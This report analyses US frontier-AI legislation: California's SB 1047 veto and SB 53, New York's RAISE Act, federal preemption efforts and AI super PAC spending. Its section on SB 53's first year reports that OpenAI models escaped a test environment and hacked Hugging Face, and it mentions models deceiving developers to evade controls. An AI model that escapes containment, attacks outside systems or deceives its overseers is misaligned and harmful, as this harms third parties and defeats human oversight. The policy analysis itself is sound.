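California and New York both have laws for frontier developers, and in each state the governor's veto power shaped what the law requires. In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers to take precautions against catastrophes. Exactly a year later he signed Senate Bill 53, which mainly requires them to publish the precautions they have chosen and to follow them. New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, but the state's governor then got legislators to replace much of it with California's text.

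### SB 1047 and the veto

State senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used at least 10²⁶ computing operations. According to a July 2025 analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer would have needed a safety protocol and a way to shut the model down before training began. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess the risks and adopt reasonable safeguards, subject to outside audits. The bill would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm.

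Before the final vote, Wiener agreed to amendments that removed a proposed regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and limited the state's power to act before harm occurred. Oversight went to a nine-member board appointed by the governor and the legislature, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Anthropic, which had objected to the division, then gave the bill cautious support. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) reported that the company still worried about a state agency's power to set binding requirements for auditors.

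The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that registered opposition. Pho (2026) recalls in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that eight of California's members of Congress also intervened, an unusual step for a state bill.

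Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was used in risky settings and applied strict standards even to a large system's most basic functions. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and accepted that California might have to act alone. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that he announced the same day that experts would help the state develop its approach.

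The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* attributes the veto to pressure from national Democratic leaders and industry lobbying. The group had supported the bill, so it is not a neutral source. But Newsom's later decision to sign SB 53 also casts some doubt on his main objection. SB 53 uses the same computing threshold as SB 1047, applies regardless of how people use a model, and places its main duties only on companies with high revenues. He may have found a focus on large developers acceptable once the duties were lighter, or that focus may never have been the main reason for the veto.

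The worked example shows why a veto favours a lighter bill. Suppose the legislature has already passed the bill, so the governor has no procedural cost. Suppose also that the governor, too, gives public benefit a weight of 0.5. The strict rule is worth 10 to the governor, but the developer would spend up to 16 to stop it, so the governor vetoes it. The light rule is worth 6 to the governor, and the developer would spend at most 5 to stop it, so the governor signs it. A sponsor who foresees this will propose the light rule from the start.

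### A second bill built on the governor's report

Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, led Newsom's expert group. Their final report, published on 17 June 2025, recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies would design and disclose their own safety practices and outsiders would have ways to check. It called for incident reporting, whistleblower protection and independent assessments, but did not endorse a bill.

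The state Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 when the bill covered only whistleblowers and a public computing cluster for researchers. Three weeks after the report came out, Wiener expanded the bill to cover developers' safety practices. His press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, presented the additions as recommendations from the governor's experts. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggested that the report may have given Wiener the go-ahead.

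This is good evidence that Wiener wrote the bill with the governor's signature in mind. The Center for AI Safety thought SB 53 was more likely to become law than SB 1047 because it required only transparency and relied on the governor's experts. The report may also have changed Wiener's view of what a first law should do, which would have led to much the same bill.

The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, requires each to publish a safety framework that explains how it identifies dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its internal use of models. The developer must follow the framework but can change it if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new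 model, it must publish summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property.

Developers with lower revenues must publish a basic report on each model and tell the state about critical incidents, but the law's fines apply only to large developers.

### What Wiener left out and what legislators cut later

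The table compares SB 1047 as passed with SB 53 as it stood after the Assembly committee's July 2025 hearing and as signed.

| Subject | SB 1047 | SB 53 after the July hearing | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Assess risks and adopt safeguards; no release at unreasonable risk | Publish a safety protocol and the results of risk assessments | Publish a framework and summaries of risk assessments |
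| Liability | Safety duties tied to liability for harm | No new liability for harm | No new liability for harm |
| Independent audits | Required | Required every year from 2030 | Not required |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut down models it controls | Developer must disclose whether it can | No specific duty |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents |
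| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Usually within 15 days, including any theft of a model's weights | Usually within 15 days, but theft of weights only if it causes death or injury |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% for repeat violations | $10 million | $1 million |

A model's weights are the numbers set during training. Anyone who steals them can run the model and retrain it to remove its safeguards.

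When Wiener published SB 53's safety provisions in July 2025, he left out SB 1047's ban on risky releases, shutdown requirement, new oversight board and liability for harm. Developers didn't have to lobby against these measures in the new bill. The largest reductions came between the two bills, so comparing only the first and last drafts of SB 53 would miss them.

Wiener's July draft didn't require audits, although the governor's experts had recommended independent assessment. The Assembly committee added annual audits starting in 2030, to allow time for enough qualified auditors to emerge. It also added the duty to disclose whether a developer could shut down its models. The final law included neither provision. Following the governor's report helped the bill as a whole, but not all of the report's recommendations became law.

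Legislators made the late cuts in amendments on 29 August and 5 September. In a second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists the cuts and says legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Besides the changes in the table, the amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. They also kept developers' assessments of risks from internal use out of public view, requiring only confidential summaries for the state's Office of Emergency Services.

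Another amendment took away the attorney general's power to update the definition of a covered developer. The state's technology department now recommends updates, but only the legislature can adopt them. This makes the law's coverage harder to narrow, but also harder to keep current as models change. But at least one amendment broadened the law, by lowering the number of casualties that counts as a catastrophe from 100 to 50.

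The San Francisco Public Press tried to find out who had asked for the cuts. Wiener's spokesperson said they came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics, but his staff would not say who was behind particular edits. Because the governor's office took part and Newsom could still veto the bill, some of the late cuts may also have been conditions for his signature. The timing of a cut therefore shows only roughly whether it was made in anticipation of a veto or as part of a bargain.

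### Where the companies stood

Anthropic was the only large developer to support SB 53 publicly. Anthropic (2025) announced its endorsement on 8 September, three days after the last major cuts to the bill, and said it had considered the lessons of SB 1047. The company preferred federal regulation but did not want to wait for Congress. It had also given Wiener's office technical help with the bill.

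OpenAI wrote to Newsom that companies complying with federal or international frameworks should count as complying with state rules. Under the final law's much narrower version, the Office of Emergency Services can accept federal incident reporting in place of the state's, but only if the federal requirements are at least as strict. Google took no public position, and Meta set up a political group to resist AI regulation.

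The trade associations TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, along with the state Chamber of Commerce, opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. The Chamber of Progress, another industry association, opposed it outright. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses (2025), it warned that vague definitions could push AI development out of California. It also criticized a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which the final bill did not contain. The Assembly committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

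### Whether disclosure is a good first step

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 with a familiar argument for process rules, that disclosures and incident reports give later legislators evidence to work with. Cuéllar, a co-author, helped lead the governor's group and has since joined Anthropic, so the defence comes partly from someone who helped design the approach.

Most large developers already had voluntary safety policies, but SB 53 requires them to publish a safety framework and fines them if they ignore it or make a materially false statement about following it. A developer that already plans to follow its framework has little to gain by fighting this, so the law should be fairly stable. But because the law specifies which subjects a framework must cover and not how safe a model must be, a company can write a vague framework that leaves it little to comply with.

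Critics say California gave up too much. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, told the San Francisco Public Press that theft of a model's weights should be a "huge red flag" for the authorities even before anyone is hurt. Companies can also remove trade secrets from their published frameworks if they explain why. SB 1047 would have given the state the right to see what they removed, but the law that passed does not. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises the late amendments that reduced the number of protected workers.

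The maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that can face one. The fines punish failures to publish, report or follow a framework, not the deaths themselves, so the San Francisco Public Press was misleading when it calculated a fine of $20,000 per life for an event that killed 50 people. SB 53 doesn't change liability, so victims could still sue under existing law. The fine is still small enough that a developer might prefer paying it to disclosing something damaging, although an enforcement case would also harm its reputation.

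The late cuts are harder to defend than the earlier omissions. A disclosure law meant to produce evidence can reasonably leave out shutdown duties and liability, but the September amendments removed sources of evidence. The state will not necessarily learn of a theft of model weights that hurts nobody, contractors who report a danger have less protection, and no independent auditor will check whether companies follow their frameworks. Legislators in Callander's race who chose disclosure to learn faster would want this information.

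### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before SB 53 was final. This version set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences and required companies to report incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of serious harm, even if nobody had been hurt. State officials could read the redacted parts of safety plans, except where federal law protected those parts. The bill also banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 had. When Newsom signed SB 53 that September, the San Francisco Public Press suggested that New York's bill might have withstood industry lobbying better.

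The RAISE Act still needed Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. New York governors often sign a bill only after legislative leaders agree to amend it in the next session, which is called a chapter amendment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) reports that Hochul threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's law. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly, negotiated a compromise. Industry-backed groups later spent heavily to oppose his campaign for Congress.

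Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. In a memorandum, she objected that it would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill passed the state Senate 58 to 1, according to the AI Law Wiki, and Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026. By the time of the vote, legislators who had supported the stricter version had little reason to resist, because their leaders had already agreed to the changes in exchange for her signature on the original bill.

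The final law shares California's revenue threshold, most of its key definitions, and its requirement that large developers publish and follow a safety framework. It no longer contains the ban on risky releases. Under the deal Hochul announced, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The New York Law Journal (2025) concluded that the law did not go substantively further than SB 53, and that pressure from technology companies had led Hochul to soften the bill.

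New York's law still differs from California's, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes some of the remaining provisions as "a marked departure." Under the law as Hochul announced it, companies have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The law also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and write rules. New York can therefore change some of its requirements without a new statute, whereas California removed a similar but narrower power for its attorney general. However, this also means developers can press a single office for weaker rules.

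The New York legislature doesn't seem to have written its bill to avoid a veto. It passed strict duties and lost many of them afterwards, so the cuts are visible in the record. But the expectation of a veto in California still affected New York's law indirectly. The compromise Wiener had designed to get past Newsom gave Hochul a ready-made alternative, and it made her veto threat more credible because another large Democratic state had just adopted it. Wherever New York copied California's text, it also took on the concessions made in Sacramento that September.

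OpenAI and Anthropic expressed support for the law that Hochul signed. A developer that already complies with California's law would face few additional costs in New York, and may prefer a similar law there to a different one. Illinois has since adopted a frontier AI law based on the same combination of safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

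### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. That July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Pho reports that the state decided the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or bodily injury. Before the September amendments, the bill also covered damage to "rights in money or property", which might have included an attack on another company's systems.

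Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An intrusion can be serious without meeting that test. Wiener told Pho that choosing the narrower law over SB 1047 had been a mistake.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). OpenAI had opposed the law, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company may have changed its mind about the risk, or wanted to repair its reputation. It may also have expected to spend more on security after the hack and wanted its competitors to do the same. It could have had several of these motives, and a public request doesn't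 show which mattered most.

No fine under SB 53 appears to have been made public so far. California's justice department estimated that it would need eight staff for an earlier version of the bill, far more than the 0.4 of a position Colorado assumed for its new AI law. But under that version companies reported incidents to the attorney general, and those reports now go to the Office of Emergency Services. The first annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until January 2027, so it is too early to judge how much evidence the law has produced. New York's law starts to apply the same month.

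### California tries again

At the end of its 2026 session, California restored part of what SB 53 had lost. Newsom signed two bills, AB 1405 and SB 813, that create a state-recognised system for auditing AI and verifying its safety, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). If more qualified auditors become available, it will be harder to argue that mandatory audits of frontier developers are premature. Newsom also approved a separate law that requires independent child safety audits for companion chatbots, so he was willing to make audits mandatory where the danger was to children.

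On 7 December 2026, the first day of the new session, legislators introduced bills that would go much further. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1, which would require developers to assess and address severe threats before using a model internally or releasing it. The state would assign independent evaluators to large developers, and the Office of Emergency Services could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protections.

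Senator Josh Becker's SB 27 goes further than even SB 1047. It would let the Office of Emergency Services limit how much computing power developers use for frontier AI research and require them to devote a minimum share to reducing risks. Attorney General Rob Bonta and two of SB 53's sponsors, Encode and the Secure AI Project, are sponsoring both SB 27 and AB 1. In *RTFB*, a reading of the two bills, AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026) argues that AB 1 would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been from the start.

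These proposals give some support to the claim that a light law can be a first step, since its sponsors have now proposed further rules. But the evidence SB 53 was designed to collect did not drive the proposals. The Hugging Face hack, which the law didn't require OpenAI to report, did more to change the debate, as did fears that AI will soon improve itself without human help. In years without such an incident, having a weak law to point to may also make legislators feel less urgency about passing a stronger one.

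Newsom's term ends in January 2027, so any bill that passes will go to his successor. The sponsors can no longer rely on what they learned from his 2024 veto.

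## Washington: attempts to override state AI laws

Through preemption, federal law can displace AI laws in California, New York and Colorado even if those states leave them unchanged. States can still require more than a federal law does if it sets a floor, but not if it sets a ceiling. Since May 2025, the White House, members of Congress and some AI developers have proposed ceilings of different kinds, but Congress has passed none of them.

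### A federal duty that one signature removed

For a little over a year, the federal government had its own rule for frontier developers. Biden's order of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to make companies report any training run above 10²⁶ computing operations and the results of their safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had finished the rule, which would have taken longer to withdraw.

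A president can't revoke a state law this way, and an act of Congress that displaces one usually needs 60 votes in the Senate. People who wanted to override state AI laws therefore looked for ways to do it without 60 votes.

### The ten-year ban and the defence bill

In May 2025, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the ban could pass without Democratic votes. But Senate rules keep provisions out of such bills if they have little to do with the budget, so Republican senators tied the ban to federal broadband funding. A compromise to shorten the ban to five years collapsed at the last moment, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

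The ban would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing", according to a commentary by LawAI, a legal research group. Republican governors objected as well as Democrats, since their states also stood to lose laws. In the worked example, the rule-maker loses 12 by repealing the strict rule and only 6 by relaxing it, so outright repeal takes much more pressure. The opposition was less complete than the vote suggests, because senators who had backed the ban joined the majority once it was clear they had lost.

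In November 2025, Trump called for a single federal standard, and Republican leaders in the House looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defence bill, which few members like to vote against. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, attributes this second attempt to the White House in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). The attempt failed within weeks. A defence bill needs Democratic votes in the Senate, and supporters of preemption still had no agreed federal standard to offer in exchange.

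### The order of December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an order directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered most burdensome, threatened states with such laws with the loss of some broadband funding, and asked two federal agencies to consider standards that might displace state rules. It asked the president's advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure, and how states themselves buy and use AI. These exemptions applied only to the bill, so the task force could still challenge state laws in those areas.

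An order of this kind cannot displace a state law by itself. The privacy group EPIC, which has contested each federal move since, argues that no president or agency can erase state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The claim about agencies is less settled. Courts have let agencies override state law where Congress gave them the power, but it is hard to find a statute that clearly gives them that power for AI models.

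The order's most visible result is the Justice Department's decision to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over its AI law. A court suspended enforcement of the law and the legislature soon replaced it, but the state's leaders had been promising to rewrite it since June 2024, so the order probably affected the timing and the bargaining more than the outcome. Other states went ahead with their own laws. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and California's SB 53 took effect in January. Illinois went further than either with SB 315, which Trahan describes as the first law in the country to require annual independent safety audits of frontier developers. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* argued in May 2026 that opponents of regulation had brought this on themselves by stalling a federal framework.

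This list can't include every effect of the order, because a legislature that dropped a bill for fear of a lawsuit or of losing broadband money would leave little record of it.

### From a ban to a trade

By mid-2026, supporters of preemption were offering federal duties in exchange for it. OpenAI published a plan for what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would copy the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then bar states from legislating on the subject (summarised in Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). The plan would add little burden for a developer that already has to comply with all three laws, and it would prevent a fourth state from passing anything stricter.

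In early June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the ten-year ban, released a similar draft, *The Great American AI Act* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026), which calls its preemption clause "Federalization of State laws regulating artificial intelligence model development". The draft would require large developers to publish and follow safety plans, report incidents, undergo audits and hire licensed outside organisations to assess whether their safeguards were good enough. *Frequently Asked Questions* (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, 2026) says the draft would raise the authorised budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, from $15 million a year to $100 million. State attorneys general could also enforce the federal duties, so that the federal government would not be "a single point of failure".

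The draft would have preempted any state law that specifically regulated the development of AI models. That included a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data and part of another on watermarking AI-generated content, though both have little to do with catastrophes. The draft would have replaced the watermarking requirements with voluntary standards. State laws on how people use AI, and general laws such as those on civil rights and product liability, would have stayed in force.

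Preemption would have expired after three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The FAQ presents the expiry date as a way to keep Congress engaged. The date would also favour the states, because passing a federal statute is difficult and developers would need a new statute to extend preemption. Without an expiry date, supporters of state laws would need a new statute to restore the states' powers.

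Few groups liked the draft. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. LawAI said Congress should not pass the draft, but that a similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers would be "an excellent first step".

### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, in July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced a bill along roughly those lines, the FRONTIER Act, with four more sponsors, evenly split between the parties. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes three tiers of developer.

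| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; annual independent audit |
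| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Continuous assessment by a licensed outside organisation |

The bill is stricter in several respects than the state laws it would displace. Developers would have to report any theft of model weights, while SB 53 requires a report only if the theft causes death or injury. Fines could reach $1 million per violation per day, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. The commerce secretary could also suspend a model's development, use or release after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only with a new finding, and the developer could challenge it at a hearing and then in court.

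The bill narrowed preemption to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on these subjects. The wording suggests existing laws might survive, but according to the summary, the clause is aimed at statutes such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The summary mentions no expiry date, so the narrower preemption may be permanent.

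Another clause would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the law's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending by agency rule, which would remove developers from the law's coverage. The summary gives the official no power to lower the thresholds, so expanding coverage would need Congress.

The changes won over some critics, including Public Knowledge, a consumer group that works on technology policy. It had opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill, according to a press release on Capitol Releases. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still objected to the preemption and pointed out that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The June draft had protected whistleblowers from retaliation, but the sponsors carried over only the parts dealing with the Commerce Department.

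The House sent the bill to committee on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action by September. That month, Trahan and fellow Democrat Don Beyer led a bipartisan group that urged House leaders to act at once (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The leaders had little time left before the elections, and the Senate was working on a different bill.

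### The Senate talks

Three senators ran those talks: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. No text was public in September, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays an outline that Reuters got from Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would owe a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though its decision could be challenged in federal court. In return, the bill would override state AI laws.

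Republican leaders were now discussing a duty of care, which Colorado had dropped in May, and a power to stop a release, which Newsom had vetoed in 2024 as part of SB 1047. This shows how far the debate had moved in a year and how highly they valued preemption.

The negotiators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted any deal to make developers work with government experts. Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. The senators later came close to a bill, but disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold, according to anonymous sources quoted by the news service Punchbowl and summarised by Newsquawk. If that is right, one company had enough influence to stall a bill that leaders of both parties wanted, though the reporting leaves unclear whether Anthropic found the bill too strict or too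 weak.

### Anthropic's own bill

Anthropic was also circulating its own bill in Congress. In July, Anthropic (2026) had said that transparency was no longer enough and that governments should "have a way to slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Politico published the company's confidential draft on 16 October, and safety advocates thought the bill would make it harder to block a model.

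*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a bioweapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court first, and no other agency could suspend a model. Outside evaluators would check developers' models, and the developers could pay them as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

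Much of this resembles the FRONTIER Act, which uses the same casualty and damage figures and also makes the Commerce Department's procedure the only federal route for stopping a model on these grounds. Both could override state laws on the same three subjects. The important difference is that the FRONTIER Act lets the secretary stop a model and then defend the decision, while Anthropic's draft leaves the model in use until a judge agrees to stop it. Going to court first would protect developers if an administration tried to use the power to punish a company it disliked. But judges have little experience assessing AI models, and because the draft applies only when a catastrophe is imminent, even a short delay could matter.

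The other difference is that evaluators would need a licence under the FRONTIER Act but could certify themselves under Anthropic's draft. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that self-certified evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding check at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of SB 53's sponsors, said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

Within four days of the leak, Anthropic told lawmakers that its preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Advocates with far less money had swayed the company because it depends on a reputation for taking safety seriously, which they could damage. They would have had less influence over a developer without such a reputation. They also needed the leak, because until then only Anthropic and the offices it lobbied had seen the text.

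### Election money

While these bills were in Congress, developers and investors used super PACs to try to influence who would vote on them. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Their model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. It built up a very large fund, used it to punish candidates who favoured regulation the industry disliked, and supported friendly candidates in both parties (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, Fairshake said it was "thanks to our efforts". It also claimed to have backed the winner in 91% of its races that year. But White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, notes that the group raised this figure by giving small sums to candidates who were going to win anyway. A reputation for winning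 is still useful, because legislators who fear a campaign against them may change their votes before the group spends any money.

Two networks of AI super PACs formed on this pattern, and preemption was one of the issues that divided them.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards, and no preemption without a strong federal standard |
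| Known donors | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | Anthropic ($40 million, to the network's non-profit arm); its chief executive, Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
| Funds | About $100 million at its launch in August 2025; just over $20 million left in November 2026 | More than $80 million raised by the end of June 2026 |

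Most of the figures come from Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) and from Sledge. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) gives Public First's fundraising total, and Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) gives its position on preemption. Anthropic says recipients may use its donations only for public education and policy work, not to influence elections. Such donations can still help a campaign indirectly if they free other donors' money for it.

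Leading the Future planned to spend $125 million in 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). In the end, all AI super PACs together spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, Stan reports, citing White's tracker.

The largest fight was over Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, who ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York City in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge gives a lower combined total of $21.3 million. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had shown other state legislators that sponsoring an AI law could draw heavy spending against them, but it had not kept a supporter of regulation out of the seat.

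After that the networks became cautious. By late October, they had put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to Sledge's analysis of federal records. The largest exception was South Carolina, where two groups linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Most of the Republicans either network supported in the closest races lost. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said in October that AI money in politics was not working.

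Fairshake did badly too. The cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. White calculates that about half of Fairshake's $154.5 million went to losing candidates.

A threat to spend against a legislator depends on a record of success, and both industries damaged theirs in 2026. This doesn't prove that the money was useless or that it lost anyone votes. The Republicans it supported were running in a bad year for their party, and candidates in safe seats may remember who helped them.

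### A stricter bill after the election

The elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January 2027. On 19 November, Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act to let states keep stronger laws, which made its requirements closer to a minimum than a maximum. She wrote that the requirements she and Obernolte proposed in the summer had once seemed the most a Republican Congress would accept, but were now "table stakes". The table compares her revision with the two earlier bills.

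| | FRONTIER Act, July | Anthropic's draft, October | Trahan's revision, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the government can act against a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent catastrophic risk | Developer fails to reduce catastrophic risk adequately |
| How | The commerce secretary issues an order | The Commerce Department asks a court | The government orders specific corrections or a pause |
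| Outside evaluators | Licensed | Self-certified | Embedded access to the largest developers |
| Incident reports | Critical incidents | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | Critical incidents and near misses |
| State laws on the same subjects | Displaced | Displaced | Stronger ones stay |

The change in the first row may matter as much as the one in the last. An official who has to prove that a catastrophe is imminent can rarely act in time. Under the revision, the official would only have to show that the developer's precautions fell short, and could order a specific fix instead of choosing between a full suspension and no action.

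### One national rule or a floor

The argument for a single national rule is that a developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, so separate state regimes would examine the same model repeatedly without making it safer each time. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office says a uniform standard would prevent "a patchwork of state regulations" and give developers "clear rules of the road". The federal government also has resources that no state has, including classified knowledge of weapons and the beginnings of a specialist testing body. And a national rule would protect people in states that will never pass their own law.

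State laws on catastrophic risk differ little so far. New York copied much of California's law, and Illinois used the same basic combination of requirements and added audits, so one well-written safety framework can meet most of the requirements in all three states. Trahan adds that California remains home to many of the world's leading AI companies after nearly a year under SB 53. That is a reasonable reply to predictions that companies would leave, though it doesn't show how a much stricter law would affect them. The bills that California legislators introduced on 7 December would make the states' laws differ far more and increase what developers could save through preemption.

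Those who want a floor can point out that a ceiling reduces the number of places where developers have to win. Suppose four states of equal size make up a country, and each has adopted the strict rule from the worked example. The developer builds one model to satisfy all of them, so it saves its 11 only if every state relaxes its rule. Each state would then lose a quarter of the public benefit, which it values at 1, plus its own revision cost of 2. Together they would lose 12, so the developer can't offer them enough to relax and the strict rule stays. A national legislature replacing all four rules at once would lose only 4 plus a single revision cost, so the developer succeeds unless that cost is at least 7.

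Federal law is difficult to change, so if Congress limited how strict state AI laws can be, that limit would be difficult to remove. If the federal rule proved too weak, or if an administration stopped enforcing it, states could not fill the gap with their own rules. The provision letting state attorneys general enforce federal duties would help when federal enforcement lapsed, but they could enforce only what Congress had written.

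This argument is stronger if policymakers are still learning what AI rules should require, as Callander argues. A permanent ceiling would then set those requirements early and end the state experiments Congress might have learned from. The June draft's three-year limit would have solved part of that problem. A national rule that was strict, well funded and easy for its regulator to update would solve more of it, and some current opponents of preemption would probably accept preemption in exchange.

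Democratic control of Congress doesn't settle the matter. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to continue but think the elections could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Trahan will have to introduce hers again. In practice, it would then need 60 Senate votes and the approval of President Trump, who has spent more than a year trying to override state AI laws. He could refuse to sign a federal floor or insist on a ceiling in return for his signature, and without a deal the state laws stay in force.

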